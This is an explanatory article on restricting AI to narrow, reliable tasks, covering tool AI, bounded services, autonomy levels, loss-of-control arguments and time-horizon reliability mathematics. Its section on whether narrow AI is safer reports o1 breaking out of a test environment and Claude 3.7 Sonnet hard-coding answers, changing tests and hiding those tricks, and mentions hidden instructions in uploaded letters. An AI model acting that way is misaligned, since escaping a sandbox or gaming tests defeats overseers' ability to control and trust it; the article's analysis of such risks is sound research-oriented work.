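# Restricting AI to narrow, reliable tasks as a deployment strategy

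## What the strategy is and who has proposed it

Restricting AI to narrow, reliable tasks is a deployment strategy in which companies, engineers or governments give AI systems modest work that the systems can do dependably, and delay or refuse broad autonomy even where the technology would allow it. For example, an insurance company following this strategy might have an AI read each claim and draft an approval, which a clerk checks and signs. It would not let the AI run the whole claims department, requesting documents, deciding and paying claims, and answering complaints while a manager looks over the totals once a month, even though the same model could do either job.

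Proposals of this kind go back to at least 2012, and they differ largely in what they would restrict. Some would allow a machine far more intelligent than any person, provided that it only gives advice. Others would let a car drive itself through a city but would not let a system with wide general abilities act unsupervised.

### Four things to restrict

The earliest a developer can intervene is during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions limiting an AI's knowledge to one domain as a way to make it less dangerous. For example, a model trained only to estimate repair costs from photographs of dented cars cannot also negotiate with a policyholder.

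Permissions determine which data and tools a system can access. The insurer's drafting assistant might have access to the claim file but not the payment system. Permissions matter most for an *agent*, an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats access as a separate means of control, giving the example of an agent that can call a calculator but cannot browse the web.

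Rules can also limit where and for what purpose people use a system, without changing the system itself. Engineers call the stated conditions in which a system may work its *operating domain* (in driving, the "operational design domain"). For a driverless taxi, these might be certain streets in dry weather. Product regulators assess a product for its *intended purpose*, the use its maker declares. A system under such rules can still contain a great deal of knowledge. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gives the example of machine translation, which can require broad and deep knowledge of the world even though the system only translates.

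A system's *autonomy* is how much it does before a person checks or approves its work. Feng and colleagues show that a developer can vary this freely without changing the system's ability. In their example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and the agent has the same model, software tools and computer throughout. As an "operator", the user does the planning, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. As a "collaborator", the user divides the work with the agent and can take over at any moment. A "consultant" can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take control directly. An "approver" and an "observer" do even less. If a person checks only the end of a long run, the steps before it form a *chain*, and an early mistake can carry through to later steps.

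Bengio and colleagues also suggest a short planning horizon, which limits how far ahead the AI can plan. This differs from frequent checking, which limits how much the AI does before someone reviews its work.

A *narrow system* is an AI confined to one stated kind of task, whether by training, permissions or rules. Some of these limits are easier to weaken than others. Retraining a model takes work, but a manager can widen its permissions in an afternoon, and rules can lapse without anyone deciding to change them, as when a tired clerk starts signing without reading. *Scope creep* is the usual name for this drift, in which people come to use a system beyond the task or conditions it was assessed for.

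### Narrow, supervised, weak, reliable

Modesty, obedience and trustworthiness are separate properties, and many systems have one without the others, though people often use "narrow AI" as shorthand for a machine with all three. The physicist Anthony Aguirre gives some examples in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay Keep The Future Human. An auction-bidding bot acts on its own but is neither general nor very capable. A small language model will discuss anything but is weak. AlphaGo plays only Go, but it is extremely strong at the game and very easy to control.

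Feng and colleagues add two cases in which autonomy and power differ. Their calculator agent has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day, though it can affect almost nothing, while a highly capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, adopts this distinction and its practical consequence: capability tests don't measure how much user involvement an agent asks for, so evaluators have to measure that separately.

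*Reliability* is the probability of correct behaviour over a stated period in stated conditions. The hardest task a system has managed is poor evidence of its reliability. Narrowness does not guarantee reliability either. Aguirre concedes that being narrow can leave systems with exploitable weaknesses in unusual cases. A door lock that recognises faces but fails at dusk is narrow and unreliable. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan and their co-authors want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged. One way to raise reliability is *abstention*, in which a system declines a case or passes it to a person when the system is likely to be wrong.

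*Tool AI* is AI that stays under human direction and does not pursue goals on its own. It can cover as many subjects as an encyclopaedia, and it can still hurt people. Aguirre compares it to a chainsaw, which is not inherently safe but is also not inherently unsafe in the way a pet tiger is.

### Advice and bounded services

The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) assessed the institute, a research charity that expected advanced AI to be an agent maximising some goal and hoped to make that goal a friendly one. He thought this plan was extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90% once somebody switched the agent on, even if a hundred of the most intelligent and experienced people in the world had checked the design.

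His example of the alternative was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to take, change or ignore. In his formulation, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions scored well.

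So Karnofsky would forbid very little besides the execution step. A tool in his sense could be fully general and far more intelligent than its users. He also allowed that a tool might propose collecting more data, with people reviewing each proposal, and that its programmers could later drop particular reviews once those steps clearly worked as intended. According to LessWrong's entry on the term, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that tool AI shared many of the agent's specification and safety difficulties.

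Eric Drexler, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, shifted the focus from the AI system to the tasks it performs. He describes many AI services, each typically delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". One of these services is developing new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general AI could do, at a superhuman level. A translation service doesn't need to preserve itself or acquire resources, and pursuing either goal would make it worse at translating. In his model, agents are one class of product, useful for some tasks.

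Drexler argues that open-ended, self-transforming agents are optional, because they would add no unique and substantial value to what services already provide. He does not propose any bans. He grants that the same services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. He predicts that competition in markets and on battlefields will lead people to give AI tactical control despite the risks, because AI acts faster. He sees only weak incentives to hand over strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, there is more time, and people can evaluate advice about them. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, has argued that economic incentives strongly favor agents.

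### Rules against combinations and against full autonomy

By 2025 some authors wanted to prohibit certain kinds of AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) reads the letters of AGI (artificial general intelligence) as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and proposes prohibiting systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most able humans. It considers systems with one of these properties the least troublesome, and would permit systems with two, though these would need major efforts to manage. Governments would enforce the prohibition by tracking and capping the computing power used to train and run AI, and by imposing strict liability on developers who combine the three properties, with safe harbours for those who build more limited systems.

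Aguirre borrows a requirement from ordinary safety engineering. The makers of any system that acts autonomously should supply a guarantee, by which he means a probability of failure and a reason to believe the number, much as other industries publish a mean time between failures. He acknowledges that cures for diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", and he still expects huge labour displacement. The prohibition need not be permanent, since humanity might choose to build more sovereign systems once it has the science and institutions to do so safely.

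Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for much the same thing. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) quotes him telling a Lisbon conference that AGI is "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". *The 95% AI*, Web Summit's summary of a talk he gave there, reports that he describes controllable tools as systems with one or two of Aguirre's three properties. In the same talk, he proposes prohibiting superintelligence until scientists can assure its safety and the public accepts it. His examples of acceptable tools are self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

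Karnofsky and Tegmark both call what they want "tool AI", but only Tegmark's version includes self-driving cars. Karnofsky's example of a tool shows the driver a route. A self-driving car drives the route itself, which makes it an agent by his definition. Evidence about driverless taxis is therefore relevant to Tegmark's proposal but hardly relevant to Karnofsky's.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, draw their line inside the software. The four authors, at the AI platform company Hugging Face, sort systems by who controls the program:

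| Level | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | The whole flow |
| Router | Which ready-made path the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | What functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when, how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
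| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues object only to the bottom row, which they define as systems that write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". In the rows above it, developers control the code an agent can access and can, for example, block its communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can cause breaches that no developer foresaw. To reach this view, they reviewed products, surveys, news and research and sorted the benefits and risks under fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Their conclusion that risk rises with autonomy is a reasoned judgement, since they did not count accidents at each level. They also cite a precedent from 1980, when computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing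 separate warning systems.

Their boundary has since become harder to apply, because coding agents now routinely write and run new programs. Whether such an agent is fully autonomous depends on whether a sealed-off computer and a list of permissions count as predefined constraints, and the definition leaves that open to argument.

### Prediction, and slow adoption

Bengio and colleagues propose "Scientist AI", a system without goals that would explain the world without acting on it. It consists of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which answers questions with estimated probabilities. They foresee using it to help human scientists, check the actions that riskier agents propose, and help researchers build more intelligent systems safely. The system would be non-agentic but not narrow, since its knowledge could extend to any subject. They propose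 it because humans could irreversibly lose control of AI, an outcome they consider extremely severe but of unknown likelihood.

The plan began as an alternative to agents but is turning into a proposal for safer ones. In an April 2026 interview, Bengio told Rob Wiblin that the world is demanding agents and that the next step after the guardrail is to build one from the honest predictor. The agent would choose actions using the predictor's estimate of how likely each one is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, presents the formal case for the predictor. Training never rewards the system for the real-world consequences of its answers, and the researchers give a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, this makes hidden goals extremely unlikely. The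 argument does not cover human misuse, honest one-off mistakes or larger agents that somebody builds on top of the predictor.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be deployed gradually even without prohibitions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan lists the "speed limits" between a new method and its wide use, including safety, laws, the reorganisation of companies, and the gap between capability and reliability. Self-driving took decades, and he expects AI's transformative effects to take decades too. On this view, a claims department would hand over each task once the software had proved reliable at it.

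*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, opposes precautionary limits on what AI companies may release, because such limits act on anticipated harms and burden firms that did not cause them. It prefers to build resilience through better software patching, rewards for people who report security flaws, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It acknowledges that an attacker, unlike a company, does not have to wait for slow organisational change. Its authors' forecast also depends heavily on companies holding back until a system is reliable.

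### Why restriction is now a choice

Karnofsky noted that practically all software ran as a tool when he wrote, so he was asking programmers to carry on as they were. Agents now work alone or in large teams, and they often finish software jobs that would take a professional a day or more. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In March 2025, the time horizon at a 50% success rate was about an hour on METR's largely software tasks. In November 2026, METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. An insurer that keeps its clerk is now choosing not to buy such an agent. It may have good reason, since a system that succeeds half the time on a 27-hour job is remarkable but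 not dependable.

The reason for restricting AI to narrow, reliable tasks might be commercial, since errors cost money. Mitchell and colleagues noted that, in early 2025, technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that make purchases autonomously, because an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. Karnofsky, Aguirre, Tegmark and Bengio worry mainly about losing control of AI altogether. These two motives can lead to opposite recommendations. A bidding bot that loses its owner's money every week is a commercial failure but doesn't threaten humanity. An insurer would want a superhuman general agent that never mishandles a claim, but Aguirre would forbid it.

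A cap on capability limits the model itself rather than its use. The Next Web reported that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Under such a cap, an insurer could still use a permitted model to run its whole claims department, or could use a model well above the cap only to draft letters. Aguirre's ceilings on computing power are caps of this kind, and he combines them with rules about autonomy and breadth.

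The case for restriction therefore rests on claims that evidence can test. If Mitchell and colleagues are right that risk grows as people cede control, restriction should make AI safer and more dependable. Aguirre's claim that humanity "may lose surprisingly little" by keeping to tools depends on how much people give up by going without other kinds of AI. Drexler expects that competition will not force people to hand over the decisions that matter most, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to move slowly. Those expectations can be tested by looking at whether limits on AI last once a competitor drops them.

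## Arguments over whether narrow AI is safer

People were arguing about whether narrow AI would be safer long before they had capable agents to compare it with. The case in its favour draws on points that Karnofsky, Drexler and Tegmark make separately. Applied to an insurer's assistant that only drafts letters about damaged cars, it has four premises:

1. A bounded task limits what the system can affect. The assistant cannot empty the company's bank account.
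2. A bounded task limits the situations the system must handle. Claims for dented cars vary less than everything else that reaches a claims department.
3. A bounded task makes testing feasible. Testers can collect a fair sample of past claims and count the errors.
4. A bounded task gives the system no reason to seek power or resources. Extra money or computers would not help it finish a letter.

If all four claims are true, a narrow system should have fewer and smaller accidents than a general agent and be easier for its owners to control, but critics have disputed each claim.

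### Limits on what the system can affect

Karnofsky thought that an AI which displays its plans would be far safer than one which carries them out. In the part of his essay reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he gives the example of Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one. He argues that neither step is an instruction to maximise anything, so the software has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. At worst, it will misinterpret the question and rank the wrong route first.

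Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that Karnofsky was criticising, argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that a planner can be dangerous even if people carry out its plans. A planner is useful on hard problems because it finds answers that people cannot find, but they often cannot check those answers. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible moves. If a far more advanced system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, biologists may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as predicted. Users who accept a dozen such answers on trust have little control over what happens, even though they carry out the plans themselves.

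Programmers could require the planner to explain its plans, but they would then have to define a good explanation. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the planner reports that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. If the programmers scored only the outcome, the planner might instead tell the patient something false because believing it would lead to a better result.

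Drexler suggests that an adviser can avoid this incentive by scoring each option on what would follow if the client chose it, with no credit for influencing the choice. A medical adviser of this kind would estimate each treatment's price and the chance of recovery, and frightening the patient would not improve any of those figures. Competition may still favour perversely appealing messages, as Drexler concedes, because a patient may well go back to the adviser who sounded hopeful.

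Drexler's change removes a motive to manipulate, but it doesn't help anyone check a plan they can't understand. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that the danger lies in the search itself. It is hard to specify a search for powerful plans that excludes catastrophic ones, and just as hard when the system only prints the plan.

How much Yudkowsky's objection matters depends on the task. A driver can compare a route with a map. A laboratory can test a small amount of the cancer protein on cells, then on animals, without understanding how the planner found it. Such checks work when a failed trial does little damage and the damage shows quickly. The objection is therefore serious for Karnofsky's tool, which could be far more intelligent than its users, but minor for a claims letter that a clerk can read in two minutes.

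A bounded task can also have large effects if a system performs it often enough. Choosing the next video for one viewer is a small task, but a company may do it billions of times a day. Drexler mentions AI that makes games more addictive and builds comfortable filter bubbles, and he sees enormous scope for advanced systems "to please the people they harm".

Restricting an AI system to a bounded task also does not protect people from its owner. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark counts today's military AI as tool AI because commanders do not want to lose control of it. A heat-seeking missile has a single bounded task, and thorough testing makes it deadlier. One reader warned that someone could ask even a benign super-assistant for world-ending code. Tegmark answered that reasonable safety standards would ban fully unrestricted assistants and permit more limited ones, and that laws already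 restrict who can use plastic explosives.

Restricting a model to a narrow task helps against misuse only when the model lacks dangerous knowledge. A model that can only estimate the cost of repairing dented doors is no use to a terrorist, but a model that can only design viruses is also narrow and could be useful to one. Restricting who may use a system is a separate measure from restricting its task.

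### Limits on the situations it must handle

A narrowly trained system has learned less but still faces every situation that arises where it operates, so limiting those situations requires restricting its operating domain. Drexler's report gives a good example. Children rarely chase balls across roads but often chase them in playgrounds, so a driving system trained only on roads may respond badly when a child runs out after one. A self-driving taxi that keeps to a few streets but has learned a great deal about children should be safer than one trained only on traffic.

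The operating domain also has to stay restricted. A factory can fence off the floor around a robot, but an insurer does not control the weather or the people who file claims. A hailstorm can bring in thousands of claims of a kind that was rare in the test sample, and fraudsters will look for photographs that the system misreads. Restricting a system to certain situations therefore works best where the owner controls the setting, or where the system can recognise an unfamiliar case and abstain.

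### Whether testing is feasible

Software has some advantages over human staff. Drexler notes that an AI system need not learn while it works, so each released version can stay fixed and earlier test results still apply. Engineers can also apply each correction to a whole fleet. If N cars run the same software and engineers promptly correct each new error, Drexler puts the chance that any one car meets a given error at no more than 1/N, because one car makes the mistake and the others receive the correction. This helps little if even one mistake is unacceptable, or if all the cars make the same mistake before engineers can correct it.

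A general agent could have both of these advantages, but a bounded task also gives testers a clear idea of the right answer and of how often each kind of case comes up. For example, they can look up what a dented door cost to repair. They would struggle to list everything that an agent running the whole claims department might do in a year, let alone mark each action right or wrong.

Tegmark includes testing in his definition of tool AI, which he calls "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". When a reader objected that such tools might not be safer than other AI, he answered that AI without a quantitative guarantee of controllability would fail the standard, and that regulators would prohibit its release. He models this approach on medicine, aviation and nuclear power. He gives the accepted failure rate for jet engines as below 0.0001% per hour, or less than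 one failure per million hours, and the accepted risk of a reactor meltdown as below 0.0001% per year.

The same reader complained that this turns "tool AI" into a new name for safe AI, and that it would include agents that act independently as long as somebody could control them. The complaint is fair, since a definition doesn't make a system safer. But Tegmark's answer shifts the burden of proof to companies, which would have to produce the number before selling a product.

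Whether anyone can measure a failure rate depends on the kind of failure. A manufacturer can run jet engines for thousands of hours and count the breakdowns. Nobody can do that for humanity's permanent loss of control over AI, which would happen at most once. Tegmark himself thinks that current methods of testing language models from the outside are likely to be inadequate. Modest tasks mostly produce errors that recur and that people survive, such as underpaid claims, and a measured guarantee is realistic for those errors.

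### Reasons to seek power

Many goals lead to the same intermediate steps. Whether an agent is supposed to earn money or cure a disease, it will usually do better with more computing power, more funds and nobody able to switch it off. AI researchers call this *instrumental convergence*. Drexler replies that it depends on the goal being open-ended. If a system's score falls with every resource it uses, a more capable optimiser will gather fewer resources. He does expect the organisations that use AI services to pursue money and influence aggressively, as organisations already do.

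Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that even a system that only gives advice might recommend turning itself into an agent. Suppose a user asks for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the AI, which is unusually good at achieving goals. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and the plan gets better as the AI gets smarter. This step need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might make the AI an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult the AI constantly and always follow its advice.

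One commenter replied that an instruction to do some finite thing "and stop" would prevent this, because an agent with a lasting goal would not stop. Armstrong answered that the instruction ends the planning but doesn't limit what the plan contains. He seems right. If an insurer asks an AI how to halve the time it takes to settle a claim, an honest answer might well be to let the AI settle claims without the clerk. The AI could give that answer without wanting anything. Another commenter asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This sort of scope creep looks more likely than a secret attempt by the AI to escape human control.

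Armstrong's argument depends on a system that can propose any plan. Software that can only output a repair price cannot recommend reorganising the company. Armstrong also acknowledged that he was describing a toy situation, and that finding out how far it generalises to the real world would be a much longer project.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more directly that AI systems tend to become more driven as companies train them to be more effective, because training rewards whatever works and engineers cannot make the result docile just by wanting it to be. OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. When asked to write programs that pass certain tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally wrote the expected answers straight into the program or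 changed the tests. Some users reported that it hid these tricks in other files. The page adds that companies are deliberately making AI more agentic because customers and investors want agents.

These examples show that giving a general model a small task does not ensure that it will do the task as intended. The model only had to pass a set of tests, and it still used means that nobody had intended. But all of the examples involve general models, and cheating on a test falls well short of seeking lasting power. Aguirre's example of AlphaGo, which is strong but easy to control, supports the case for narrow AI. Yudkowsky himself has allowed that a superhuman theorem-prover could plausibly work without being an agent. He worries more about tasks that require a system to understand and change the world.

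In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky also objects that he sees no way for everyone to restrict their AI to safe, weak problems. If he is right, an insurer's narrow assistant could be safe while a system built by someone else still endangers the world.

### Narrow services joined together

Suppose the insurer buys four services, one each to read claims, price repairs, look for fraud and send payments, and each has passed its tests. The company then adds a program that routes work between them to reduce costs. The program finds that claimants often give up when their claims spend months in the fraud check, so it sends more of the honest claims there. Each service still does only its own task, but the department as a whole behaves like an agent with a bad goal.

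Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this kind of problem in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a critique of Drexler's model. Something has to combine the services when a new task arises, and doing so well takes a broad understanding of the world, long plans and authority over the other services. If this overseer pursues its own goals, it can use the services to achieve them. Ngo also expects organisations to remove people for efficiency. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice or on the way another AI carries it out, the company has little reason to keep them and may tell the combined system to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

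Drexler's main answer is that a collection of services need not form a single mind with a single aim. Some services can compete to propose solutions while others compete to find faults, and critics with no memory of earlier rounds will find it hard to collude. The overseer could itself consist of several bounded services. Drexler does not consider the problem solved. He sees no clear line between agents and non-agents, and warns that coupled services could develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

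More fundamentally, Ngo doubts that the services can stay separate. He argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He uses his own essay as an example. To write it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how to divide that work among services. This is partly a claim about competition, which is better tested with economic evidence than with argument.

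The two disagree less about safety than they appear to. Ngo thinks that superintelligent services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than superintelligent unified agents, if both existed. In practice, the insurer can't test the department just by testing its four services separately. Somebody also has to set limits for the combination, including what the routing program may optimise.

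### A narrow product built on a general model

In his report, Drexler envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single language model can translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code, and developers then adapt it to a particular job. When Drexler reviewed his predictions after GPT-4 appeared, he found this somewhat reassuring, because a general model makes it easier to build focused products, and further training and instructions help keep the model on task. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful, unitary agents would be more valuable or safer.

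But he also conceded that a model that can imitate many kinds of people can play the part of an AI trying to conquer the world, if somebody prompts it to. He had argued that general agents would be more complicated to build than services, and he now thought that language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. General agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and he thought people would probably develop them.

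An insurer might choose between two claims assistants that look identical to the clerk using them. One is a narrow model, a small network trained only on photographs of cars and repair bills. It lacks the ability to write emails, so no trick will get it to write a fraudulent one. The other is a narrow product, a general language model instructed to discuss only car claims. It still has all the abilities it has been told not to use, and these could become available if a claimant hid a contrary instruction in an uploaded letter, an administrator changed the settings, or a thief copied the model and discarded the instruction.

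Permissions are harder to get around than instructions, because separate software enforces them. If the language model has no connection to the payment system, it cannot pay anyone, even if a claimant has persuaded it to try. This protection depends on how good that software is, and it does not cover what the model writes to the clerk. The narrow product is also harder to test than the photograph network, because the language model accepts any text, while the network accepts only photographs.

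Training a model on a narrow task may not produce a narrow model. Yudkowsky gives the example of a system trained to drive red cars. It will also be able to drive blue cars, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common, though its makers might teach it to refuse. Researchers have to find out by experiment how far this applies to other pairs of tasks, such as repairing and attacking software or advising and manipulating people, because it depends on how much of the model's internal processing the tasks share.

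### What survives for each restriction

The four premises fare differently depending on whether the insurer restricts the system's training, its permissions, the rules for its use or its autonomy:

| Restriction | Limits what the system affects? | Limits the situations it meets? | Makes testing feasible? | Removes reasons to seek power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on one domain | Yes, outside that domain | No | Partly, since there are fewer abilities to test | Probably, for simple tasks |
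| Permissions | Yes, except through people and other services | Partly, if they limit what comes in | Partly, since there are fewer actions to test | No, but they remove some of the means |
| Rules on place and purpose | While people obey them | While people obey them | Yes, if use matches the test conditions | No |
| Less autonomy | Yes, if a person can judge each step | No | No, but a person may catch errors in use | Partly, if the tasks are also short |

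The premise about effects is the best supported, and permissions support it most firmly because they work whatever the system's goals are. The premise about power is the least secure for systems that make open-ended plans, and no restriction in the table establishes it. The table also suggests combining restrictions. For example, an insurer could use a model with broad knowledge, deny it access to payments, confine it to car claims and have a clerk read each letter. Each measure would cover a gap in another.

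These arguments do not show how large the remaining risk is. A system without access to payments cannot send one, but logic alone cannot establish how often a tired clerk will approve a bad letter or how often a general model will ignore its instructions. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he had not made much progress on specifying how much safety is gained by having a person approve an AI's suggestions. In 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supports more work on AI safety but wants much fuller analysis of the classic arguments before he would urge people to leave other good work for it. The same caution applies to arguments that narrow AI is safe. An insurer choosing between the assistant and the agent needs to know whether each will mishandle one claim in a hundred or one in a million,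 which it can learn only by measuring their error rates.

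## The mathematics of dependable performance

A small error rate per step can make a long task unreliable. Suppose an AI agent settles an insurance claim in *n* steps, such as finding the policy, reading the repair bill and subtracting the deductible. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps fail independently, and any single failure makes the result wrong, then it settles the claim correctly with probability p^n.

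An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will get a ten-step claim right about 90% of the time, and a hundred-step claim only about 37% of the time. To get the hundred-step claim right 99% of the time, it has to get 99.99% of its steps right, which means making one mistake in ten thousand steps instead of one in a hundred.

A hundred separate letters are a much easier job, even at the same error rate. If an assistant drafts each letter correctly 99% of the time, the chance of a perfect batch is still 37%, but the insurer doesn't need one. It gets about 99 good letters and one bad one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* draws the same distinction by counting a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Restricting AI to short tasks can therefore make its work more dependable without making any single step more accurate,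 because one mistake no longer spoils everything after it.

Real steps are not fully independent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous AI systems, describes experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely for models that answer without reasoning first. When Qwen3 reasoned first, its accuracy at the hundredth turn stayed relatively stable. If errors lead to more errors, a success rate measured over the first few steps overestimates reliability on a long job. However, an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better than p^n predicts.

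### A half-life for AI agents

What counts as a step is often unclear, so the Oxford researcher Toby Ord measured tasks by time instead in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He reanalysed METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard rate*. This means that if the agent has not failed yet, its chance of failing in the next minute is the same throughout the task. The minutes measure how long a skilled person would need for the work, however quickly the AI does it.

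A constant hazard rate makes success decay exponentially, as radioactive atoms do, so the time horizon at a 50% success rate is a half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If T50 is the 50% horizon, the longest task the agent completes with probability p is

T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

This gives a horizon of about a third of T50 for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. Each further nine (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) divides the horizon by ten.

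Ord found that this curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's own, which has an extra parameter. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. The ratio is a quarter, whereas Ord's model predicts a third. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, METR's figures for the same model in March 2026 were about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio slightly above a third.

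*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours for public models. On Ord's model, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. An insurer that can tolerate one failure in a hundred would have to limit such an AI to jobs that take a person less than half an hour.

That limit would rise as models improved. When Ord wrote, horizons were doubling every seven months, so the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026, which would shorten the delay to a little under two years.

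### Why the shape of the curve matters

The 23-minute figure depends heavily on assuming a constant hazard. METR instead fits a log-logistic curve, on which the success rate for a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β). The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 0.8 and the same T50 of 27 hours, the 99% horizon is about 5 minutes.

Hamilton (2026) tried a third curve, the *Weibull*, which engineers and doctors use for the lifetimes of machines and patients. Its shape parameter k is 1 for a constant hazard, below 1 if the hazard falls as time passes, and above 1 if it rises. Hamilton's estimates of k were between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. All three curves in this table pass through 50% success at 27 hours:

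| Success rate required | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.7 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 17 seconds | 2 seconds |

The curves differ by a factor of about two at 80% and more than fifteen at 99%. Existing data are too limited to show which is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for seven others. He estimates that researchers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at failure rates near 0.01%, while METR's larger public data set has 228.

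Hamilton's results led Ord to conclude in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably don't have a half-life after all. Every model had a k below 1, which suggested to him that the hazard falls as a task goes on. If so, agents do better than he had thought on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones, which are the tasks a cautious company would give them. He noted that the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the log-logistic's. He found the Weibull slightly more plausible, but called horizons at 99% "deeply uncertain".

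In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026), Ruiqi Zhao proved that this kind of curve cannot show how the hazard changes within a task. Suppose every claim an insurer handles has a constant hazard, but half the claims are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. About 25% of all claims fail in the first hour, but only 17% of the survivors fail in the second, because most of the survivors are easy claims. When all the claims are plotted together, the hazard therefore appears to fall, even though it is constant for each claim. Zhao also showed that a rising hazard within each task could produce any log-logistic or Weibull curve, however precisely researchers measure it.

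Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard is constant or rising. If it is constant, completing a two-hour task twice is as likely as completing a four-hour task once. If it rises, completing the four-hour task is less likely, because that task includes a risky late stretch that the two short runs avoid. This comparison still works when some tasks are easier than others. But Zhao has to assume, among other things, that runs of one task are independent, that long tasks are not an inherently harder mix than short ones, and that a two-hour task resembles the first half of a four-hour task.

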